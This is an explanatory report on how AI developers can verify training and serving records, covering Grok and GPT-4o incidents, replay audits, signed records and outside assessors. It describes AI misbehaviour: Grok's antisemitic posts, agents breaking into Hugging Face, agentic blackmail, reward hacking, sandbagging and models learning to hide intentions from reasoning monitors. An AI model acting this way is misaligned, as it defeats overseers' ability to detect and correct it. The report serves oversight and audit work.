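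The July fault began at about 11 p.m. on July 7, when a software update elsewhere in the code brought back instructions that xAI had stopped using, much as Knight Capital's new code had restarted Power Peg. Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Staff noticed the next morning, but the update stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m., according to xAI's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Staff experimented with the instructions and found the lines responsible, including one telling Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI removed the old code and restructured the system. It did not say in its statement who had approved the update.

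The May incident was a failure of change control because somebody got around xAI's review procedure. The best fix is to make review impossible to skip, for example by having servers reject any prompt without a recorded approval, as Google's Borg does with unreviewed code.

That fix would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, which went through every stage of OpenAI's review. OpenAI needed to test for sycophancy or give more weight to its testers' doubts. More approvals from people looking at the same good scores would probably not have changed the decision.

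The July incident is a reason to compare the full prompt that reaches the model with the approved prompt. A reviewer who read only the code change might never have seen the old instructions.

### What an outside user can know

One name can cover several versions of a model, as with Mythos Preview. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT under that name. Some developers offer dated versions that are meant to keep the same weights, but faults like Anthropic's, which were in the serving system, can still affect them.

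Published prompts are more useful, and X users caught the February change by reading one. But these prompts help only if they match the ones in use. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison points out that one line xAI blamed in July was missing from the history of its published prompts. xAI was updating that history by hand, and Willison recommends publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live.

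Even a complete prompt history doesn't record what a model finds on the web. Willison (2025) reports that later in July, xAI discovered that Grok 4 searched the internet when someone asked for its surname, and could find a viral meme about "MechaHitler". A system that searches the web can start to behave differently even though nobody at the company has changed anything.

Companies' own notices can be incomplete. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) reports that by September 9, 2025, Anthropic had announced that its routing fault affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests and was resolved. The full account, published eight days later, disclosed that the share had peaked at 16 percent and that the fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until September 16. On September 12, Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3 to the models affected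 by the compiler bug.

Outsiders can run their own tests, but small changes are hard to detect. To reliably notice a fall from 80 to 77 percent correct, a user would need about 2,900 independent questions before the change and another 2,900 after it. They would also have to test the right product. The 2026 changes affected Claude Code but not the interface programmers use to reach the model directly, so tests through that interface would have missed them. Fortune (2026) reported that some Claude Code users said they felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's responses to their complaints, and that several said they had canceled their subscriptions.

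Public code gives outsiders a much better chance of finding the cause of a problem. Fitch (2026), a Codex user, traced a slowdown to a security change OpenAI released on October 1, 2025. The change removed settings that tell programs where to find their libraries, so tools that Codex started could silently use much slower libraries. OpenAI had missed this in its own investigation that month. Fitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, with a way to reproduce it, and OpenAI approved a fix the next day, 100 days after the first affected release.

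Outsiders can't inspect private servers in this way, but a developer could attach a configuration number to every answer and publish a dated list of what changed between numbers. Users would then know when a change to the system might have affected the answers, although without technical proof they would have to trust that the number was correct.

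## Checking that the records match what was run

A manifest, like a configuration number attached to an answer, is only a statement by the company that wrote it. Software may have logged the wrong value, or somebody may have lied, as the Tacoma foundry's director of metallurgy did about steel for submarine hulls. Retesting the steel could have exposed the fraud much sooner. A training record can be checked in a similar way, by repeating part of the run and comparing the result with the record.

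### Why a repeated run gives different weights

An auditor can load a recorded checkpoint, run the recorded code on the recorded data and check whether the next checkpoint has the recorded hash. But the hashes will rarely match, even if everyone was honest, because computers round numbers, and rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, gives an example with three numbers:

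(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

The computer keeps only about 16 digits, so adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ leaves 10²⁰ unchanged, and subtracting 10²⁰ then gives 0. If the two large numbers cancel first, the result is 0.1.

A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of GPU split it differently, which can change how the result is rounded. A training run does a vast number of these calculations, and each step builds on the rounding errors of the last. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU, with the same software and random seed. Repeated runs on one type gave identical results, but runs on different types gave models that drifted further apart as training went on.

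The same GPU can also add numbers in a different order when its workload changes. Thinking Machines, an AI company, gave a Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0, which removes the random choice of tokens, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The company attributes the differences to variation in how many requests a server handles together, which affects how the software divides up its sums.

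Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant operations so that the order stays the same however busy the server is, and all 1,000 answers then matched. The rewritten operations were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after one improvement. The company hadn't put much effort into making its version fast, so the gap could probably shrink.

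Two training runs can also differ on the same machine with the same batch because of the *backward pass*, in which the software works out how to adjust each weight. One widely used program for this step lets parallel threads add to a total in whatever order they finish. Another version avoids this but does 40 percent more arithmetic for that operation.

### Replaying part of a run

Calculating with extra digits and then rounding usually removes the small differences, but it fails when a result is close to the midpoint between two values that the computer can store. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of 10.02 + 13.162813186645508 + 0.2. The nearest values in a 16-bit format are 23.375 and 23.390625, and the true total is almost exactly halfway between them, so the result can round up or down depending on the order in which the numbers are added.

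The researchers have the trainer log which way it rounded any result near a midpoint, so that the auditor can round the same way. With this log, the auditor's weights matched the trainer's exactly for every pairing of the three GPU types. They tested this on a full training run of an image model with 23 million parameters and on fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 roundings per step.

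The log is large because the trainer can't tell in advance which few entries the auditor will need. For GPT-2, the log took up about 20 megabytes for a step of 512 tokens, or 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a run of 1 trillion tokens would produce about 39 petabytes of logs, even for a model far smaller than today's frontier models. Training also took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer, which would add 18 to 36 days to a 90-day run. Every frontier run is spread over many machines, a case that Srivastava and colleagues leave to future work.

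An auditor could more realistically replay short segments of the training run on the same type and number of chips, using software that adds numbers in a fixed order. This should remove the need for rounding logs, though nobody has shown that it works at the scale of a frontier run.

The trainer can commit to its records with a single hash, the root of a *Merkle tree*. It hashes every checkpoint, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until only the root is left. Changing any checkpoint changes the root. If an auditor repeats the whole run and gets a different root, the two sides can compare the hashes one level down, follow the first branch that differs, and repeat. With 1,024 checkpoints, they need ten comparisons to find the first one that differs. A judge then only needs to rerun the segment of training that ends at that checkpoint, which also protects an honest trainer from a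 false accusation.

The developer should hand over the root before the auditor chooses which segments to replay. Otherwise the developer could prepare honest records for only those segments.

The chance of catching a false record depends on how many segments of the run it affects. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and someone secretly adds 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough to compromise the models in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If the documents are scattered at random, about 22 percent of the segments contain at least one, and an auditor who replays ten random segments has a 92 percent chance of finding a mismatch. If all 250 are in one segment, the chance is only 1 percent. An auditor should therefore also pick some segments deliberately, especially near the end of training and around restarts.

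These figures assume exact matching, where even one extra document changes the hash. They also assume the record omits the poisoned data. If the manifest lists the poisoned file, the replay will match, so somebody still has to inspect the data.

A dishonest trainer who knew which GPU the auditor would use could also tamper with the rounding log. If *n* results were close to a midpoint, the trainer could choose among 2ⁿ slightly different models. All of them would come from the approved data and settings, so Srivastava and colleagues think the trainer couldn't plant a backdoor of its choice this way, though they don't consider the question fully settled.

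Reinforcement learning is harder to replay because the model writes its own training examples. The software that generates the model's attempts usually calculates slightly different probabilities from the software that updates its weights. Thinking Machines made the two sets of probabilities match exactly in a small experiment, so an auditor could in principle regenerate the attempts. Without an exact match, the developer has to archive every attempt and its reward.

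### Proofs with a tolerance

If an exact replay is too difficult, an auditor can accept a result that is close enough. *Proof-of-learning*, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, takes this approach. The trainer saves checkpoints during the run and records which data it used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and accepts that part of the run if the distance between the resulting weights and the saved ones is below a set tolerance.

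The tolerance has to allow for normal differences between GPUs, so a dishonest trainer can hide changes of a similar size. Suppose the weights from honest repetitions differ by as much as 1 unit, and the verifier sets the limit at 1.5. A trainer who secretly adds a few documents that move the weights by 0.3 could easily pass. According to Srivastava and colleagues, several researchers have also shown that a trainer can forge a proof-of-learning record.

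Frequent checkpoints leave less time for differences between honest runs to build up, so the verifier can set a tighter limit. But saving GPT-2's weights at every step would take 2.78 gigabytes each time, about 140 times as much storage as the rounding log. Changing the GPU moved the weights much less than changing the order of the data, so a verifier who allows for some difference could still catch a trainer who used the data in a substantially different order from the recorded one.

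*Proof-of-training-data* has the narrower aim of establishing whether a model was trained on the data in its record. Choi and colleagues proposed a version in 2023 that relies on models' temporary tendency to do unusually well on examples they have just trained on. A verifier can test a saved checkpoint on the examples that the record places immediately before it. If the checkpoint does no better on those than on examples the record places later, the record is probably false.

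Srivastava and colleagues say this method withstands several known attacks on proof-of-learning. But it works only for supervised learning, in which a model learns from fixed examples, so it would miss the kind of training in which Anthropic and OpenAI accidentally graded reasoning. The temporary effect may also not always appear. The method is probably also weak at detecting a handful of secret documents, because the verifier can test only the examples on the list.

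A cryptographic proof needs neither a tolerance nor a trusted auditor. The trainer proves that it carried out the specified calculation, and others can check the proof without learning the client's private data. However, these proofs are slow to produce. One system from 2024 took 22 minutes to prove a single training step on 16 images for a model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take more than four years. Srivastava and colleagues' replay method took 6 seconds per step on a comparable task, so replay is far more practical for now.

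### Signed records and trusted hardware

Using signed records takes much less computation than repeating a calculation. Google's build system signs a certificate that lists the source code behind each program, and a developer can do something similar for data. The software that filters web pages signs a statement containing the hash of the pages it received, its own version and the hash of its output. The tokenizer's statement records that output hash as its input, and each later step is linked to the previous one in the same way, up to the finished checkpoint. SLSA, a public framework for securing software builds, and Atlas, a proposed framework for machine learning, use signed records of this kind.

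An auditor can quickly check the signatures and will notice if somebody swapped a file between two steps. But an administrator with enough access could make the system sign a false statement, so the people who launch training runs shouldn't also control the system that signs their records.

*Hardware attestation* moves some of this trust to the chip. The chip holds a secret key, hashes the software loaded into a protected area and signs the result. An auditor who doesn't trust the machine's owner can then confirm that a particular program started on genuine hardware. If that program also hashes the data it reads and the checkpoint it writes, the signed report can link the code, the data and the model.

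The auditor still has to trust the manufacturer and whoever checked that the program does what it is supposed to. A frontier run uses thousands of GPUs, and Srivastava and colleagues point out that the guarantees disappear if an attacker extracts the key from even one. They add that the protected mode slows down training.

### Anthropic's checks

In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it had built a prototype to check, on live traffic, that outputs come from a specific set of weights. The concern, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), is that very sophisticated attackers might get into the company's systems and modify a model after training. While developing the prototype, the company began signing all its internal token traffic. The signing has already caught one fault, which Anthropic describes as extremely rare and benign.

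Catching a rare fault is a good sign, but the roadmap doesn't explain how the prototype decides whether an output matches, or how often it is wrong. Those details matter because a server running the correct model can give 80 different answers to the same question. A checker could feed the recorded answer back through the model and confirm that each token was a likely choice, but that needs a tolerance too, and a slightly altered model might stay within it. The prototype also can't show how Anthropic trained the weights it recognizes.

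Anthropic aims to have comprehensive, centralized records of all its critical AI development activities by January 1, 2027. It wants AI to search these records for security threats and for concerning behavior by insiders, including AI models. One purpose is to make sure nobody has manipulated a model's training. Central records could also have helped with the accidental grading, if Redwood's guess is right that nobody was checking every environment.

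AI can read far more of these records than people can, but its audits aren't yet dependable. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating. The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, who said the results from these agents were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

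Anthropic could test how well its system works by planting false entries in the records and counting how many the system catches. It should also avoid relying on a model to examine records of its own actions, because a model that had tampered with its training could hide the evidence.

Anthropic no longer routinely runs one check on its data. It had planned to review a representative sample of post-training data and rewards for egregious conflicts that Claude could detect between them and its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. The review found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, and a more recent repeat on a sample flagged nothing.

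Dropping the review makes sense if the other reviews are good, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting a null result. But the result means little without the number of examples reviewed. If a review of 1,000 random examples finds nothing, up to about 0.3 percent of the data could still be faulty, or 30,000 examples in a set of 10 million. The Navy's SUBSAFE standards slipped in the 1980s after years without a loss, which is also a good reason to keep at least an occasional second check.

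### Reviewing a training run from outside

Outside testers have mostly examined models rather than the process that made them. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* reports that the company gave outside labs early checkpoints of GPT-5 to test for dangerous abilities and deception.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that this isn't enough. Apollo tests models for *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing goals their developers don't want. It worries that signs of scheming could appear partway through training but no longer be visible by the final checkpoint. Apollo intends to do these assessments itself, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the argument doesn't depend on who does them.

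Apollo divides an assessor's work into three levels: testing intermediate checkpoints, inspecting the data and rewards, and reviewing a log of the developer's interventions during the run. The third is very close to checking a change history. For each intervention, the log would record what staff noticed and what they did about it, such as adding a dataset or going back to an earlier checkpoint.

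Reading this log could reveal a pattern that isn't visible in any single change. For example, staff might notice alarming text in a model's reasoning and add a dataset of nicer-looking reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but Apollo argues that after enough repetitions it becomes hard to distinguish from training directly against the model's chain of thought, even though no grader ever read that reasoning.

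Developers are reluctant to open their training runs to outsiders. Apollo distinguishes between secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, and secrets that fit in a sentence, such as an algorithm. An assessor can study bulk data on the developer's own machines, with limits on how much data leaves those machines. A short secret is harder to protect because the assessor will remember it, so the usual safeguard is a confidentiality agreement.

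Apollo suggests starting small by choosing two nearby checkpoints that behave very differently and sharing only the data used between them. If the assessor also had the code and settings, they would have nearly everything needed to replay that part of the training run. Inspecting the data without also checking that the model was trained on it would be wasteful.

### OpenAI's outside assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what assessors can receive, which varies by task and includes checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

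| Assessor | What it will examine | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Models and checkpoints, training data, records of interventions, flagged behavior, some staff |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and evaluation attempts, and monitoring records from that run |
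| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Models, tests and results, safety case documents, some staff |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Six Apollo researchers will work at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report, says they will also receive relevant code and the results of reinforcement learning runs, with the available reasoning and rewards. Those records could help Apollo look for accidental grading, especially if it can also see the exact text each grader received.

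This is much more access than outsiders usually get, but far less than an employee has. METR had said in October that independent researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Apollo can speak only to approved staff, and OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

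In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages could be very important for checking records, because an engineer may change a learning rate by hand and explain the change in a message while the manifest still lists the original value. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

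The publication terms are better than the criticism might suggest. According to Apollo's announcement, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can then explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

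Zvi, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomes the agreements but says that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. None of the announced tasks seems to include checking training records against a replay either. Without that check, Apollo's conclusions about what the training rewarded will depend partly on whether OpenAI supplied the right data.

### Internal and outside audit

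A developer could also check its records through *internal audit*, a function that examines a company's own controls and reports directly to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, note that internal audit is standard in listed companies and financial firms. They also point to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it must make someone, not necessarily an internal auditor, responsible for assuring the board that they manage systemic risks adequately.

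Gomez and colleagues separate audits of a model's behavior from audits of the systems around it and of the company's governance. The second group mainly covers configuration records, along with logs and access controls. These controls change more slowly than models, so an audit of them should stay useful for longer than a safety test that a new jailbreak can make obsolete. It also relies less on scarce AI specialists. In late 2025, the researchers found little evidence that checks at frontier developers covered organizational controls.

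An internal auditor can replay segments of training runs on the developer's own chips, read internal messages and work throughout the year without sending secrets outside. Its weakness is independence, because the company it examines pays its staff and can dismiss them. Reporting to the board reduces this pressure, but only if the board is willing to overrule managers who want to release a model.

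The public is more likely to believe outside assessors, but these assessors see less and usually stay for only a few weeks or months. According to Zvi, three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired argued that the terms of the new assessments would make it easy for the company to hide things. The researchers may not be neutral, but they knew from working there what an assessor could miss.

The mix of an internal head of audit and outside specialists that Gomez and colleagues describe would suit this work well. Internal auditors could do most of the replays and check that datasets match their hashes. An outsider could choose some of the segments to replay after the developer has committed to its records, watch those replays and publish the results. This would keep most secrets inside the company while preventing it from choosing which replays the outsider watches.

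As of late November 2026, no internal auditor or outside assessor appears to have published a check of a frontier training run against its records. Apollo plans two public reports on its work at OpenAI, and Anthropic's central records aren't due until January. A useful first report could fit on one page and include how many segments were replayed, who chose them, how many matched exactly and why the others didn't.

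## Which safety claims depend on traceability

Checking a training record takes a lot of work, and many safety claims can be checked without one. Anyone with access to a model can measure how often it refuses to help with a bioweapon, regardless of what the developer recorded about its training. But no practical number of questions to the model can confirm that the developer never trained it on the refusal test itself.

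### Five kinds of claim

The table sorts safety claims by how much they depend on records.

| Kind of claim | Example | What records contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The model that testers examined is the one users now reach | Necessary: hashes of the weights and the configuration of the serving system |
| Absence | The developer never trained the model on this test, or against this monitor | Necessary: a full list of the data, and of what every grader and filter could read |
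| Extent | This fault reached these five models and no others | Necessary: lineage, including the models that wrote training data |
| Cause | The model flatters users because of this reward | Helpful: a list of suspects for an experiment to test |
| Behavior | The model won't help anyone build a nerve agent | Not enough, however complete the records are |

Claims about identity, absence and extent concern the history of particular files, and a model's answers provide only weak evidence of that history. Testing a model can sometimes disprove such a claim, as when the model completes a benchmark's canary string, but a model that can't complete the string may still have trained on the questions. Dates can occasionally prove a claim of absence, because a model that finished training in March can't have trained on a benchmark written in June, but this argument relies on a record of when training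 finished.

Claims about cause are harder to support. Anthropic's risk update for Claude Mythos Preview lists several ways a model could become misaligned, meaning it acts against its developer's intentions. Some should be visible in the post-training data, such as a reward for the bad behavior itself or for a milder habit that grows into it. Others would not be visible there. A habit could survive from pretraining, a dataset could be unbalanced even though every example in it looks harmless, or a model could deliberately produce harmless-looking data.

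Anthropic believes that pretraining was the root cause of blackmail by Claude models acting as agents, and took several months to develop a remedy. It attributes Mythos Preview's occasional willingness to take concerning actions to get around obstacles mainly to accidental generalization, so it wouldn't expect to find direct evidence of the cause in the training data. It thinks that gaps in what the training environments covered were important, and that mistakes in building them may have contributed. A good archive lets staff test each suspected cause by training models with and without it, but they still have to run the experiments.

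A claim about a model's behavior covers every prompt anyone might write, and nobody can yet calculate from a list of datasets and rewards how the model will respond to them all. In its sketches of possible safety cases, Anthropic says it is probably infeasible to guarantee an AI system's real-world safety mathematically. It wants a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that puts a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

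Real assessments mix these kinds of claim. Zvi quotes the four claims that Apollo Research will examine at OpenAI, all about whether models could covertly work against their developers:

- "Training did not incentivize subversion" is an absence claim, so Apollo needs the training data and the log of interventions.
- "Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion" is about behavior. Apollo can test it directly, as long as it knows which checkpoint it has.
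- "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use" is an absence claim about use, and depends on how complete OpenAI's usage logs are.
- "Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable" combines several kinds of claim.

To check a claim that something was absent from training, assessors also need to talk to employees, because an engineer may remember a dataset that nobody recorded. NPR reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could easily discourage someone from mentioning an embarrassing mistake.

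### What Anthropic kept out of Mythos Preview's training

Anthropic's risk update includes several claims that something was not part of training. These matter because training on a test, or against a monitor, can improve the result without improving the model's behavior elsewhere, which Anthropic calls "Goodharting".

Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview against any monitor that reads its chain of thought or its activations (the internal numbers a model computes as it works), but it lists two exceptions. Reward code was accidentally given access to the model's reasoning in about 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes. Some of the fine-tuning data also came from earlier models' transcripts, which were screened by filters that could read those models' reasoning.

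Filtering training data can teach a model to hide its intentions, even though a filter gives no reward. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of a developer's 10,000 transcripts and admits it in its reasoning in 80 of those. A filter that removes transcripts with admissions leaves the other 20, so all the cheating in the new model's training data is unadmitted. The size of any such effect on Mythos Preview would depend on what Anthropic's filters targeted and how much cheating they missed.

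Anthropic describes a less direct influence in a footnote. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. The chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A developer could keep every grader away from a model's reasoning and still produce a model that had inherited the habit of leaving things out. A claim that something was absent from training should specify how many generations of models it covers.

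Anthropic also says it doesn't train directly against its alignment audits or the monitors it uses during training and deployment, but its responses to their findings affect training indirectly. To limit overfitting, staff who investigate a problem first build a small, fixed test that recreates it. They adjust their fix until the model does well on that test, without using the audits or monitors, and take the training data from a third source. The audits and monitors can therefore still give a fair result afterwards.

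Anthropic took similar care with the training environments it added after employees had begun using an early version of Mythos Preview. Staff designed them to be unlike the company's evaluations and didn't revise them in response to evaluation results. The most worrying behavior had appeared in employees' real work. Anthropic didn't try to copy those situations in training either, so any improvement in how later versions behaved in such work had to come from generalization.

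An auditor could use a manifest to check that the test files are absent from the training data, but developers can overfit to a test without training on it. Anthropic acknowledges that repeatedly adjusting the training in response to an evaluation could have an effect similar to training on it.

For example, suppose staff train 20 versions of a model, all of which would behave well in 90 percent of cases, and choose the one that scores highest on a test with 200 questions. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of:

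√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200) = 2.1 percentage points

If the scores vary independently, the best of 20 will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the true rate. The top-scoring version therefore scores about 94 percent, although it is no better than the others. Its manifest would be accurate but would not list the other 19 versions. To support a claim that nobody tuned the model to a test, the record has to include every time staff ran the test and what they changed as a result.

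Anthropic concludes that the risk of Mythos Preview overfitting its alignment evaluations is low. Its procedures make this plausible, and listing two exceptions makes the claim more believable than a flat denial would. But these are only the exceptions Anthropic had found by the time it published the update.

### A worked argument: the monitor is informative

Suppose a developer wants to claim that the reasoning monitor is informative for a hypothetical model M. This means that if M attempted something complicated and harmful, its reasoning would probably reveal the attempt and the monitor would detect it. The claim has at least six parts.

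| Sub-claim | Evidence | If the records are lost |
|---|---|---|
| Testers examined the same M that is now in use | Matching hashes and serving configuration | No support |
| M needs written reasoning for the harmful tasks in question | Scores with and without reasoning | Staff can still measure this |
| M's reasoning means what it appears to mean | Scores after someone paraphrases the reasoning | Staff can still measure this |
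| Training didn't teach M to hide its intentions | The exact text that graders and filters received, and the source of any transcripts | Almost no support |
| M can't keep a plan out of its reasoning, even if told to | Tests with a secret side task | Weaker, because M may have trained on similar tests |
| The monitor notices bad plans that M writes down | Transcripts of known misbehavior | Weaker, because staff may have tuned the monitor on the same transcripts |

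Anthropic has published evidence of most of these types for Mythos Preview. The model can handle much longer math tasks with written reasoning than without it, so it seems to rely on the text. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" also helps slightly, so some useful calculation can happen without a readable trace. Anthropic considers this less worrying because the model can't use the filler to build one step of reasoning on another.

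In SHADE-Arena, a test with a secret side task, Mythos Preview's success rate stayed low even after staff searched for the prompt that would help it most. A version they had trained to comply with harmful requests did slightly worse, so reluctance alone probably doesn't explain the low success rate.

In tests, the monitor reliably detected all the datasets that researchers had previously used to cause broad misalignment in other models. But it missed one reward hack because an *inoculation prompt* had told the model that the hack was allowed. Such prompts are meant to make a model less likely to learn during training to break rules in general. Anyone interpreting the monitor's results therefore needs to know which prompts were in use.

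If the developer loses M's records but keeps the model and all the tests, it can fix the identity problem by hashing the current weights and rerunning the tests on them. This costs money, but the new results will apply to a known model.

It can't recover the history of M's training in the same way. Suppose the previous model cheated on 100 of 100,000 tasks and admitted it 90 times, and the monitor flagged every admission. For M, the monitor flags only 9 tasks. There are at least two possible explanations:

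| | Tasks where M cheated | Admissions | Cheating the monitor missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| M cheats less | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| M has learned to keep quiet | 100 | 9 | 91 |

The monitor's output is the same in both cases. If staff can recognize cheating from the finished work, such as a program that just prints the expected answers, they can count it directly without the training record. But a reasoning monitor is most valuable when the finished work looks fine.

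More tests would help, but they can't fully replace the record. In SHADE-Arena, the prompt contains the secret task, which Anthropic points out could make the model more likely to mention it. A goal that M acquired in training would not be in the prompt, so it might be easier for M to conceal. Mythos Preview can also probably recognize that it is in a test, and Anthropic can't rule out that it deliberately underperformed. Anthropic thinks the obvious remedy, training a copy to do its best against a monitor that reads its reasoning, would make the copy unrealistically good at hiding things.

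If the developer then finds the records, and they show that no grader or filter could read M's reasoning, the second explanation becomes much less likely. The tests are also easier to interpret once staff can confirm that M never trained on them. Several important things remain unproved:

- Anthropic's paraphrase test for Mythos Preview covered only math. M could write in a way that hides its meaning when it does other work.
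- Some harmful actions need little written reasoning. Anthropic gives the example of subtle sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work.
- M might leave things out for reasons unrelated to grading. Anthropic cites studies in which models often omitted important, unflattering information from their reasoning.
- M may have read about reasoning monitors in pretraining. The archive would contain the documents, but it wouldn't show whether M had learned to avoid monitors from them.

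The developer can reasonably conclude that M would find a complicated plan harder to carry out secretly than openly. Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion for Mythos Preview and calls its reasons "fairly strong". This conclusion is useful, but it falls far short of showing that M has no harmful plans.

### What OpenAI asks for

On September 28, 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published guidelines for continuing large training runs. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that AI safety cases can easily become as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new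 complexity.

The fullest news account of OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training is 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. According to the article, the documentation should cover how training shapes the model's behavior, how sandboxes contain it, and how monitors watch it. The evidence includes automated and human reviews of datasets, searches for faulty environments, attacks on the sandboxes by testers, and checks on whether the model can tell when it is being tested.

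A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent similar to those at Naval Reactors. The training team must respond to it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to verify the argument.

In its guidelines, OpenAI wants developers to keep every transcript of an agent's activity in training, evaluation and internal use in a form that nobody can alter. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives write-once storage as an example, and also reports that automated graders should not be able to see a model's reasoning. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not pretraining data or the serving system.

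*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that OpenAI also wants developers to be able to easily identify every later use of a misaligned model so that they can undo its effects. The article gives generating data and grading as examples of such uses. A claim to have identified every use is an extent claim, and a developer can make it only with a lineage record that includes those uses.

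A transcript archive records what the models did, but not what engineers changed between steps. Neither 卜 nor IT之家 mentions a manifest or a dated log of changes to a run among the requirements, but several of the requirements would be hard to meet without them. For instance, OpenAI wants investigators to look for the root cause of serious misbehavior with *ablation* experiments, which remove one ingredient and repeat the training. Investigators can't do this unless they know the original ingredients. OpenAI also wants a plan to pause every affected run if a new discovery, such as a security hole, undermines the safety argument. Carrying out that plan requires knowing which runs are affected.

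An explicit requirement for change records would be better. The guideline on graders shows why, because Anthropic and OpenAI both broke rules of this kind by accident. A safety case that cites the guideline should also include evidence of what the graders received.

Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists further headings from the guidelines, including analysis of earlier runs and the ability to roll back. Zvi thinks OpenAI would be far ahead of current practice if it fully implemented them, but doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is that the approach relies on people listing the risks in advance.

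Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI assesses the model and its safeguards together at each stage. It relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how the model will behave. It measures monitorability during training and before deployment.

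In its overview of this process, OpenAI emphasizes tests of behavior and safeguards and doesn't mention change records. But a staged review depends heavily on identity claims, which say that the model reviewed is the same one that moves to the next stage. If staff fine-tune the model again after its review, the review no longer describes it exactly.

### Process evidence and product evidence

Safety engineers disagree about how much the way a system was developed should count as evidence that it is safe. Process evidence describes the development work, such as reviews, data checks and approvals, and includes most configuration records. Product evidence describes the finished system, and for an AI model it comes mostly from tests.

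Feakins and colleagues argue that work on AI safety cases has paid too little attention to process. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. In such industries, a safety case develops along with the system and stays in use until the system is retired. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not simply because test aircraft haven't crashed. Manufacturers test how engines cope with birds, but that is one step among many.

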